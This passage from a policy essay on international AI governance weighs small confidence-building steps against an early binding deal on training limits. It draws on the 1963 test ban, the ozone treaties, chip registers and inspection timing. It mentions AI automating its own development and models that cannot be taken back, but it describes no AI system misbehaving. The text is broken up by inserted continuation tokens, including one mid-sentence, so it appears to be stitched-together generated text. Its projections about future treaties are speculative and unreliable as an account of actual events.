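| 2029–2031 | A fund that shares AI profits with states that keep the rules | Rules to keep, and companies or states that pay in | United States and its allies | Much |
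| 2032–2036 | Decide whether to raise, keep or lower the ceiling | Several years of safety research, and a way to settle disagreements | A council of the parties | Much |
| 2032–2036 | Joint development, if states still want it | Years of inspections without serious cheating | United States, China and chip-supplying states | Much |
| 2032–2036 | Provisional rules on space factories and digital voters | Several years of open debate | A small state at the UN General Assembly | Some |

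The six-month reviews follow from the shrinking response time in Gan's model. Inspectors who need ten months to notice cheating would be quick enough at the start of his pause but too slow a year later.

If AI automates its own development in 2028, a ceiling planned for 2029 would come too late. Governments would have to bring it forward and rely on whatever they had built by then. Barnett mentions a last resort in which states switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the power is off. This would need little new technology, but everyone would lose the use of AI, and inspectors could check only the chips they knew about.

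### Start small, or seek the large deal now?

Supporters of gradual steps can cite the test ban, which Kimball and Boese call a "tentative" first step. It was the first negotiated agreement to regulate the superpowers' nuclear competition. Governments that have already answered each other's alerts and compared test results would have experienced negotiators and fewer misunderstandings to clear up. Small steps are also the only ones the Trump administration currently accepts.

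But the 1963 test ban also shows how a small agreement can take the place of a larger one. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before, nearly all of them underground. The treaty had ended most of the fallout that frightened the public, which probably weakened the demand for a full ban. The UN didn't adopt a full ban until 1996, and the US Senate later rejected it by 51 votes to 48.

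Proposals for a large deal soon, such as MIRI's and Plan A, argue that AI will keep advancing while diplomats build trust. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the Plan A group thinks people cannot stop superintelligence but can slow it enough to prepare. Every year without limits brings better algorithms and more chips, and may bring a model that nobody can take back.

The two papers on timing support different sides of this dispute. Barnett's argument favours acting before something irreversible happens. In Gan's model, a pause that starts before monitoring is cheap does not last long. If a year of preparation halved the cost of monitoring, the pause would last 31.8 months instead of 18.9. If only the expected length of the pause matters, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the opportunity during that year is below about 41%. Someone who expects AI to automate its own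 development within months should not wait, while someone who expects this in the 2040s has time to prepare.

Finke proposes an agreement that limits AI from the start and leaves only the conditions for relaxing those limits until later. Governments could then sign earlier, before agreeing on what makes AI safe enough, though they would still need monitoring from the first day. In the ozone case, the Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to study the ozone layer, and binding limits on the chemicals that damage it came only with the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would set limits immediately because AI advances much faster than ozone loss did.

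The two camps agree on more of the early work than their slogans suggest. MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, lists groundwork that governments could begin today. Governments should prioritize small steps that a large deal would need anyway, such as a chip register and a trial of monitoring tools, over another declaration of principles. If they spend 2027 and 2028 only on talks and hotlines, they will have better relations but still no way of checking whether a limit is being obeyed.

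They should therefore start the technical work in 2027, at the same time as the incident channel but under different officials. The White House may suspect that a chip register would lead to global governance, but it already wants to stop chip smuggling, which a register would help with. Beijing would see a register run by Washington as another export control, so each country could instead count its own chips and exchange only the totals at first.

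Diplomats could meanwhile draft an agreement on a training ceiling without committing their governments to it. The draft could specify what evidence would lead the two sides to resume talks within days, such as a report from any developer that AI does most of its research without human help.
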